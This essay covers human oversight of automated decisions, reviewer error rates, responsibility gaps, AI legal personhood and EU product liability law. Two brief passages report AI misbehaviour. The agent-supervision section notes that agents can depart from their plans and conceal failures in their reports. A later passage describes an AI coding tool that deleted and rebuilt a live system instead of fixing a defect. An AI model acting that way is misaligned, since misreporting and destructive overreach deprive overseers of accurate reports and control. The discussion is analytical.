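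The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Legislators narrowed the new bill further. The drafts on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue for damages, but the final one leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

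### Approving, monitoring and auditing

In the most familiar kind of oversight, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as the human arbitrator does in the American Arbitration Association's service. The reviewer sees every case, but only one at a time. In monitoring, the system carries on unless somebody intervenes, so a person supervising a self-driving test car has to notice a problem as well as solve it. Auditors review hundreds or thousands of decisions together afterwards.

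An auditor can find faults that someone reviewing one case at a time cannot see. For example, each loan refusal can look reasonable on its own, so unequal error rates between groups of borrowers show up only across many decisions. But the audit comes too late for people already refused, unless the lender reopens their cases.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations often need several layers of oversight. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many scans and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer can also order retraining based on patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The easiest form of success is for a person to take over when the system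 fails or reaches its limits. The next is for the person to detect the system's errors. The hardest, which they call synergy, is for the person to correct the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision. She corrects 80 of the errors (40%) but also overturns 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions (3%), so the number of errors rises from 200 to 414. She agrees with the system in more than 96% of cases, so her employer might well think her careful, but only about one in five of her 374 reversals is right.

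To do any good while catching 40% of the errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 80 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or about 0.8%. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns, review reduces errors only when *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). The same reviewer can therefore be useful with one system and harmful with another:

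| Errors before review, out of 10,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 294 | 414 |
| 700 | 280 | 279 | 699 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |

The reviewer's checks neither improve nor worsen the outcome overall when the system is wrong about 7% of the time. If the developer lowers that error rate further and nothing else changes, her checks make the outcome worse.

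Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, which they may not be. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals of a disability payment. The reviewer's reversals give the payment to 80 people who should have received it and 294 who should not have. Her work is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Many people would accept that it does when the applicant needs the money to live on. An agency that looks only at its own budget would conclude that her work is not worthwhile, since every reversal costs it a payment.

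A reviewer who approves every decision leaves the system's error rate unchanged. The deployer pays her and can still tell the public that a person checks every decision.

### What experiments have found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies could therefore give false reassurance about flawed systems, and that agencies should have to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt it.

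Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better, which fits the arithmetic above. People with AI also did better than people without it, which is a good reason to give a doctor an AI adviser but does not show that adding a doctor improves on the AI alone. The experiments date from before mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

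*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* has since tested whether professionals stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

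The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's recommendations and a third saw the generic model's. Everyone with a model also saw how each characteristic had affected its recommendation. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

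The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair model to suit that preference.

It is less clear how strongly the advice influenced people. In an earlier account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This could be consistent with the main finding, because people who rarely take advice can still take good and bad advice equally often.

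Participants in the experiment also had a reason to discriminate. The researchers reported that the generic models were right about 91–92% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%, but they did not check this on a separate set of applicants. Someone paid by results could sensibly prefer the more accurate model. Unlike the participants, real recruiters have to worry about discrimination law, but many also answer to managers who want results. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

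### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-known reason reviewers miss wrong decisions. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, in which participants followed a robot guide instead of a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A related problem is anchoring, where a reviewer who sees the machine's answer before forming her own is more likely to agree with it.

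Article 14 deals with automation bias by requiring developers to help overseers stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. This gives some support to the paper's argument, but no group used the generic model without the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning made any difference.

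People also become less alert when they watch a system that is nearly always right. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover the aircraft. Office reviewers have more time to correct a mistake, but they too may see dozens of sound decisions between errors, as in the earlier example where only one decision in 50 was wrong.

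Many reviewers also have too little time. Reviewing 10,000 files takes about 333 hours at two minutes each, but 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each, which is more than a year's work for one person. The deployer usually bought the system to save that labour, so reviewing every case thoroughly would undo much of the saving.

Even unlimited time does not help a reviewer who has only the information the system had. Suppose a faulty door scanner records that a warehouse worker missed three shifts, and software recommends dismissing him. A manager who checks the scanner records will find the same three missed shifts. She would discover the error only by asking the worker, his supervisor or a colleague. SB 947 lets employers corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it, so this manager could probably satisfy the statute without asking anyone. Htin describes an even harder case, in which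 a hospital uses AI because it detects tumours from patterns that people cannot see. A doctor there cannot verify the AI's findings by looking at the scan.

Reviewers can also lose their skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, yet must do that work themselves when it fails. A loan officer who has spent five years only confirming a model's recommendations may no longer be good at assessing borrowers herself, and a new recruit may never have learned how.

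Disagreeing with the system can be risky for the reviewer. Htin points out that social workers who use predictive software face blame either way. Critics accuse them of ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, or of enforcing its bias if they go along with it and it discriminates. Agreeing is also less work for a reviewer who has to explain each override but not each approval. Managers add to the pressure to agree when they set quotas for speed or treat a high override rate as poor performance.

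### Supervising AI agents

The supervisor of an AI agent has to judge a series of actions, such as file edits or payments, rather than a single recommendation. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that how companies now build and deploy agents works against effective oversight. The user has to judge whether each action is safe, accurate and within the plan while doing her own work. She also has to follow the agent's reasoning, tool choices and messages to other programs, which appear faster than she can read them. After many harmless requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

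Users also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But an agent can depart from its plan, and its reports can conceal failures. If an AI developer trains its models on users' feedback, careless approvals could teach the next version that a bad action was acceptable.

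This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The research on automation bias and loss of attention is decades old and comes largely from aviation and other industries. The evidence on agents is recent and includes users' own accounts of boredom, and Mitchell and colleagues describe some of it as early. The mechanism is still plausible. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day, reviewing them takes more than six and a half hours at two minutes each, or about half an hour at ten seconds each. Few people would spend two minutes on each request, because they could often do the task themselves in that time.

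Careful users can have a high approval rate too. If one of those 200 requests is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99.5% of them, and a user who never reads anything approves 100%. To tell the two apart, the developer would need to know whether the user approved the harmful request. Asking less often could help both users, if the agent took reversible steps on its own and stopped only before steps that would be hard to undo. But the developer would have to predict which steps those are, and an agent's actions can have consequences nobody foresaw.

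### Designing better review

A reviewer can reduce anchoring by recording her own judgment before she sees the system's. Htin suggests that a judge could write down her reasoning on a sentence before seeing a risk score, and that the software could then prompt her to reconcile the two if they differed. Suppose a person working alone is wrong in 10% of cases, the system is wrong in 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 cases they would disagree 1,160 times, and those disagreements would include 180 of the system's 200 errors. But the system would be right in 84% of the disagreements. Always accepting the person's answer would raise total errors from 200 to 1,000, so the disagreements need further review, preferably with new information.

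The method is expensive because somebody has to decide every case from scratch. People and machines also tend to find the same cases difficult, so in practice reviewers would catch fewer of the system's errors. The method suits a small number of serious decisions, such as prison sentences, better than a million card payments.

Deployers can measure their reviewers by seeding the normal work with test cases whose right answers are known. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer corrects 40 of 100 seeded errors, her true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The deployer must also seed correct decisions, or it will reward reviewers who overturn too much. It needs more correct decisions than errors because the rates it must tell apart are low. Among 1,000 correct decisions, a reviewer who overturns 3% will reverse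 about 30, and one at the break-even rate of 0.8% will reverse about eight. Seeded errors must look like real ones and must never take effect. They also make errors more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert and so overstate how well they normally perform.

Tests of this kind would also give regulators stronger evidence than paperwork does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has had training and has an override button, but the reviewer who raised errors from 200 to 414 could easily pass it.

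Referring only selected decisions to the reviewer makes better use of her limited time. Suppose the system sends her only the 1,000 decisions it is least sure of, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. At the same rates as before, she corrects 48 errors and adds about 26, so the total falls to 178, whereas it would rise to 414 if she reviewed all 10,000. In the 333 hours she would need to spend two minutes on each of 10,000 files, she can spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000. If the extra time let her correct 70% of the errors she sees and overturn only 1% of the correct decisions, about 125 errors would remain.

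Eighty errors never reach the reviewer because the system assigned those decisions high confidence. A faulty door scanner doesn't lower the software's confidence, and a model that has learned a prejudice may assign high confidence to prejudiced decisions. Deployers can reduce this risk by adding a random sample of high-confidence decisions to the reviewer's queue and by letting affected people request a review.

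Limits on workload address fatigue and haste. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers also rotate supervisors, train them to recognise their own fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. Htin would add training in how the system fails, including simulated failures, so that reviewers practise handling a serious malfunction before they face a real one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clearer guidance on when to override the system and data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are sensible, and some have long been used in aviation, but they still need trials with AI arbiters that count errors before and after the change. A deployer that adopts them without measuring the results is assuming that they work, which is the kind of assumption Green criticised.

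Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system. A benefits officer who corrects the same mistake eight times in a week has evidence of a fault in the system, but the next claimant affected may go to a colleague who misses it. Article 14 requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend it in certain circumstances, but the decision to suspend may rest with a manager several levels above the person who noticed the fault. The deployer can instead let any reviewer pause a category of decisions during an investigation, and promise not to penalise reviewers for false alarms. It must also search its past decisions for the same fault, because people who were wrongly refused may not know that anything went wrong.

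Stopping an AI system can also cause harm. Claimants still need their payments while the software is off, so the deployer must keep enough staff who can decide cases without it. A self-driving car on a motorway has to reach a safe place before it switches off.

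## Can responsibility go missing when a machine decides?

If a reviewer misses a wrong decision, the person it harms will usually want somebody to answer for it. Some philosophers think there may be nobody who meets the usual conditions for blame, even though someone ought to answer for the harm. They call this a responsibility gap.

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department feeling feverish and weak. A nurse records his temperature, his pulse and a breathing rate of 24 a minute, which is fast but not unusual in an anxious patient. The triage software gives him a low urgency score, and she follows it, as she has hundreds of times. He waits four hours with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and surgeons later have to amputate his foot.

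Three organisations shaped that score. A developer trained the model on records from other hospitals, where staff often left the breathing rate blank if it was normal, so the model learned to treat a blank as normal. A records company supplied the software that passes the nurse's entries to the model. The latest update made the software send the breathing rate a few seconds late, after the model had calculated the score. The hospital chose the score below which patients could wait. Each organisation tested its own part in the usual way, and none knew enough about the others' work to predict the result.

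### Why nobody might be responsible

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do. He began with a condition that most philosophers accept: people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, what was likely to happen. The maker of a machine that follows fixed instructions meets this condition, because she can work out from the instructions what it will do. Matthias argued that nobody meets it for a machine that learns, because its maker did not write the rules it follows and the machine may change them in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control how it will behave in a new situation. He thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

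The triage model does not change in use, but the argument still seems to apply. Nobody wrote a rule that a blank field means a healthy patient or knew that the model had learned one. The nurse could have overruled the score, but she did not know that it did not reflect the breathing rate she had just entered.

Matthias's claim about foresight depends on what people have to foresee. Suppose the hospital sees 500 patients with sepsis a year, and tests show that the software scores 4% of them too low. Nobody can say which patients these will be, but the hospital can expect about 20 a year. A missing input after a software update is also a familiar kind of fault, even if nobody foresaw this one. Matthias's claim is therefore true of this man's score but false of low sepsis scores in general. Negligence law mostly requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a driver who speeds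 past a school can't defend himself by saying that he didn't know which child would step out.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

The patient might want an explanation, an admission of fault, punishment for whoever was at fault, and money for his treatment and lost wages. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that writers on the subject had treated different problems as one, and they distinguished four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to the people affected why the harm happened. In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain a decision to the public. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use the system don't recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm.

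The law often makes people pay compensation without blaming them, as it does with employers under vicarious liability. Matthias's argument is mainly about blame, so even if it is correct, the patient could still be entitled to an explanation and to money. The patient could also fail to get them for more ordinary reasons. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses "accountability vacuum" to describe clinical AI projects in which the organisations have not clearly divided the work of checking, monitoring and correcting the system. Laws may well apply to such a project, but each organisation can assume that another tested how the parts fit together.

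Compensation would not satisfy everyone, because people who suffer a serious wrong often want the wrongdoer punished. A machine can't deserve punishment, and the humans behind it may not be guilty enough to deserve it either. John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016. He worried that the public would look for scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, though he also saw a chance to question how much punishment matters. Punishing the software would not help. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* cites the objection that a machine can't contest a guilty verdict, so the supposed punishment would only be discipline.

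Somebody chose to install a hospital's software, so a patient harmed by it can reasonably ask whether that choice was a good one. This makes the harm different from one caused by an earthquake, which people cope with even though it has no culprit.

### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers have answered Matthias by looking at such earlier choices. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argued that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can control whether it inflicts harm, even though the weapon selects its own targets, and so can be responsible as the person in command. The hospital's managers similarly decided to use the software and could have switched it off.

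Daniel Tigard (2021) argued that technology creates no responsibility gap, because we can hold someone responsible in many ways besides blame, including demanding reasons and correcting behaviour. Some of these could even apply to machines. Engineers can correct the triage model to protect future patients, but that does little for the man who has already lost his foot.

Peter Königs (2022) asked those who believe in a responsibility gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would matter. If the law compensated victims and gave companies good reasons to be careful, he doubted that having nobody to blame would do much harm. His argument is persuasive about harm, but people who think wrongdoers should suffer even if their suffering does no further good will not accept it.

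A further reply is that using a system on patients is itself the fault if nobody can predict what it will do. Whether this is right depends on what the hospital knew beforehand. Suppose that nurses working without the score would underrate 8% of sepsis patients, or 40 a year instead of 20. The hospital's decision would look sensible if it had established this before installing the software, even though some of the 20 might have been safe under the old arrangement. Had it never checked, it would be to blame for exposing its patients to an unknown risk. Such checks can reveal serious failures. A hospital study published in 2021 found that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American warning system, missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

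European law may turn this moral objection into a legal one for some systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. However, this conclusion would not cover a fixed model such as the one in the example, and the relevant duties do not apply yet.

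Even a careful hospital will harm some patients, and there may be nobody who deserves blame. The same is true when a careful surgeon's patient dies, so this problem is not specific to AI. The triage case is less usual because three organisations each saw only part of the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) argues that words such as "autonomous" and "unpredictable" mislead lawyers, and that the main difficulty is how widely the human causes of a harm are spread. Political theorists have called this the problem of many hands since 1980, when Dennis Thompson used the phrase about government officials.

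### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

The most detailed recent attempt to sort out those hands is Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, which appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hilbert argues that every machine learning system starts from a goal that a person specified, and that people make further deliberate choices at each later stage. He divides these choices into five layers:

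| Layer | Who makes the choices | Choices in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Investors and developer | To predict who needs urgent care |
| Training | Developer | To use records in which a blank often meant normal breathing |
| Deployment | Companies that supply and use the system | How data reach the model, and which scores mean that a patient can wait |
| Use | The person using it | To enter the readings and follow the score |
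| Continuing care | Users and operators | Whether to look for changes in the scores after an update, and correct them |

An investigator would then ask three questions about each party. The first is attribution, or whether the conduct was intentionally theirs, and under what description. The second is causation, or whether their choices contributed to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The third is apportionment, or how large their share should be. Hilbert grades fault on the scale lawyers use, from intending a harm, to knowing of it or recklessly ignoring the risk, to carelessness.

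Hilbert uses a die to answer the point about unpredictability. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the odds, even though it does not choose any particular roll. He imagines a die that causes damage if the same number comes up five times in a row, and puts the chance at 0.01%. That is the chance for one particular number. The chance for all six numbers together is about 0.08%, so if 100,000 customers each rolled five times, the manufacturer should expect about 77 accidents. It could redesign the die or warn its customers, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to those who ignored it. Likewise, the triage developer chose a process that would score some patients with sepsis too low, even though it did not choose this man's score.

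This works well when one choice clearly explains the harm. Hilbert gives the example of an American health algorithm that decided which patients got extra care. No one meant to discriminate, but the designers chose the wrong objective when they used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

But tracing a harm to people's choices does not show that any of them chose badly. Matthias could accept all five layers and still say that nobody in the triage case foresaw enough to deserve blame. Hilbert compares developers to parents, who shape a child's character without controlling what the child does. The comparison has limits, because common-law courts generally hold parents liable only for their own carelessness, such as leaving a gun within reach. Hilbert does establish that there is always someone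 to question. He thinks this would change only if a system could replace its goals with ones that owed nothing to human input, which no existing system can do.

The framework also gives no formula for dividing responsibility. Hilbert says a party bears more of it the more specifically it intended the particular output. That could count against the nurse, because only she made a choice about this particular patient. He also considers what each party knew or should have known, which would count in her favour. He accepts that it is hard to divide responsibility among several companies and to prove fault inside an opaque model, that some harms appear only after deployment, and that lawsuits are too slow. Hilbert is not a detached observer, though that does not make his argument wrong. He has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and his paper thanks a lawyer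 who represents thousands of people suing such companies.

### Blaming the nearest person

Blame may fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the test driver but not the company.

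The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly calls a human overseer who soaks up legal responsibility a "liability sponge". An article in Harvard JOLT Digest warns that duties to oversee AI could turn the ordinary limits of human attention into automatic breaches of the law. If so, a rule that legislators meant to protect patients would mainly give the hospital somebody to blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a required review step often gives companies somebody to blame too.

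Medsker and Virmani describe a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025, caused by an AI coding tool called Kiro. Its task was to fix a defect, but it deleted and rebuilt a live system instead. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad. The permissions probably did matter, but an organisation decides what permissions its engineers have and whether an AI tool may use them. Medsker and Virmani say that the engineer absorbed the liability, although they report no penalty against the engineer.

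Health workers seem especially likely to be held responsible. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of earlier research, found that writers tend to put health professionals in charge of the AI they use and to hold them responsible on the grounds that there is always a human in the loop. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* points out that if clinicians remain fully liable, developers and hospitals can pass on to clinicians the risks of systems that only developers and hospitals control. But clinicians who are shielded from liability whenever they rely on a certified system have less reason to examine the patient for themselves.

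The nurse in the example should therefore still face some questions. She had seen the man and knew his breathing rate. If he was also confused and grey in the face, a competent nurse should have called a doctor whatever the score. If he looked like dozens of others in the waiting room, it is hard to see what she did wrong. Medsker and Virmani suggest three useful tests of whether a reviewer had real authority. They ask whether she knew what information the system had used, had time to consider it, and could actually overrule the system. The nurse fails the first, because her screen did not show that the breathing rate was missing. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* counts holding the wrong person liable as a liability gap, because those who are responsible still do not pay.

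### What would count as real control?

Philosophers have also looked for ways to prevent a responsibility gap before anyone is harmed. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

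The triage software meets neither condition. Tracking fails because the score would have been the same at 14 breaths a minute as at 24, even though a fast breathing rate is a reason to see a patient sooner. Tracing fails because the developer understood the model but not the hospital's records system, the records company understood only its own software, and the hospital's managers understood neither very well. The nurse's signature would not change this. The hospital could have used the two conditions to discover that it lacked control, even if the patient had not been harmed.

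A system can also respond to immediate reasons but not to wider ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents, which take too many small actions for anyone to check them all. The paper proposes that the person in charge write down in advance the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it must weigh, and when it must hand control back to a human. That person then inspects what the agent has done over time and revises the instructions.

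The hospital could use this method by stating that overlooking a case of sepsis is much worse than examining a healthy patient early, and that the software must give no score when a vital sign is missing. The second rule would have left this man's case to the nurse's judgment. Even if nobody had thought of that rule beforehand, a weekly comparison of scores might have revealed a sudden drop after the update, though possibly too late for him.

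Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets these instructions must answer for harms within her role even if she did nothing wrong, which they call strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person who could not have foreseen a harm, and has no policy to correct, has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply, following Kiener's earlier work, that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. She therefore owes the victim an account, which may justify or excuse what she did. She is open to blame only if it does neither.

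This closes the gap in explanations but not the one in blame, and Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate the victim. They also limit their account of responsibility to one person in charge, not several people or an institution, so it does not directly cover the developer, the records company and the hospital together. But they argue that one party's responsibility does not shrink because another is responsible too. Each of the three could therefore owe the patient a full account, and none could satisfy him by pointing to the other two. Baum and colleagues also warn that written instructions and inspection records can become mere show. They conclude that nobody should deploy an agent in high-risk work until developers can build one that people can properly instruct, inspect and correct.

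### Making the AI a legal person

Another proposal is to make the AI itself legally responsible. In 2016 a draft report for a European Parliament committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", required to compensate for any damage they cause. The next year Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea, but the Commission did not propose it as law. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), courts still treat AI systems as objects, much as they treat dogs, which can injure people but cannot be liable for it.

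Legal personality does not require a mind. A company, for example, can own property, make contracts and be sued. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, argues that societies can give an AI some of a person's duties without all the rights. An AI could be liable to sanctions, for instance, without having a vote. The paper's main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, there might be nobody to sue. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

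The triage software doesn't have this problem, because the patient can find all three organisations. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody is accountable for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that they compare an AI that helps prioritise emergency patients to a pit bull, which is dangerous but has an owner. The hospital or the manufacturer can be liable for the AI. One of the researchers, Jordi Weinstock, would give a status like a corporation's only to agents that nobody can trace to a human.

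The main objection to wider use of legal personhood is that a legal person without assets would shield its makers from liability. Suppose the triage developer could register its model as a person, give it £50,000 and make it solely liable for its mistakes. A patient who lost £2 million would recover 2.5% of that sum, while the developer kept its profits. Businesses have used ordinary companies in a similar way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided in New York in 1966, a pedestrian hit by a taxi tried to sue the owner of ten companies, each of which had two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance. The court held that the pedestrian's complaint, as it stood, did not justify making the owner pay personally.

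Legislators could require every electronic person to hold enough capital or insurance. But if a developer or hospital has to provide the money, personhood would add little, because legislators could place that duty on the developer or hospital directly. The comparison with ships is also limited, because a court can sell a ship for a good price and the owner loses it, whereas a seized copy of a program may be worth very little and its maker can run another. Personhood is more useful for an ownerless agent that holds its own money, since the victim would have a defendant and something to seize. If the agent had spent the money, the victim would still need another source of payment, such as the industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds that Weinstock suggests.

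## Who pays when an automated system injures someone?

Someone injured by an automated system can usually find a company to sue, but proving the claim is harder. They must prove that they suffered damage and that either fault (for negligence) or a defect (for strict product liability) caused it.

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate, uses software to set the dose of morphine from the patient's weight, age and breathing. After a hip operation, a woman receives far too much morphine, stops breathing for several minutes and suffers brain damage. Scans and medical records show the damage clearly.

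A defect is harder to prove. An engineer can take an ordinary pump apart and find a cracked valve, but a faulty model may contain no single wrong line of code. The manufacturer may also have updated the software since the accident, so that the same readings no longer produce the same dose. An overdose doesn't prove a defect either, because a nurse may have typed the wrong weight or a sensor may have slipped. Suppose investigators traced ten earlier overdoses with this type of pump, four to the software, three to typing errors and three to loose sensors. Software would then be the most likely cause of the next unexplained overdose, but with a probability of only 40%. A claimant with no other evidence would lose, because the claimant must show that a defect was more likely than not the cause.

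To prove causation, the patient must show what would have happened without the defect. If the software ignored her slow breathing, she needs to know what dose a working version would have given her and whether she would have stopped breathing anyway. Unlike the manufacturer, she cannot run corrected software on her readings to find that dose.

### The European Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is meant to make such claims easier to prove. It replaces the EU's 1985 law on defective products and keeps manufacturers strictly liable. It applies to products that companies first supply or put to use from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrects an error in the original text, which left out products supplied on 9 December itself.

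Under EU product liability law, software is now a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. This includes AI systems, whose developers count as manufacturers. The rules do not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Information is not a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective just because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It is unclear which rule courts will apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the chatbot is an AI system but supplies information.

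Under Article 8, the injured person can sue the manufacturer of the whole product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both, and can recover the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stores and ships the product. If none of these companies can be identified, she can ask the shop to name one of them or its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same applies to some online marketplaces.

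A hospital that only uses a pump is not on this list, so the patient would have to sue it under national negligence or contract law. But a hospital that writes its own dosing software is a manufacturer under the Directive, and a hospital that retrains a model it bought may become a manufacturer if the change creates new risks.

Article 7 defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, other products likely to be connected to it, and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, which explain the Directive but are not binding, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer may therefore have to pay even when, on Matthias's argument, nobody deserves blame.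 The recitals add that a warning does not make a defective product safe, and that foreseeable use can include a user's lapse of concentration.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company.

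A developer can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers will probably try this defence, because nobody can test a complex model on every possible input. But the defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the developer knew, so it should fail if a recognised testing method would have exposed the fault. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

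Article 6 lists the damage that qualifies for compensation: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of data that the owner does not use professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself or property used only for work. A person who suffers any of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves.

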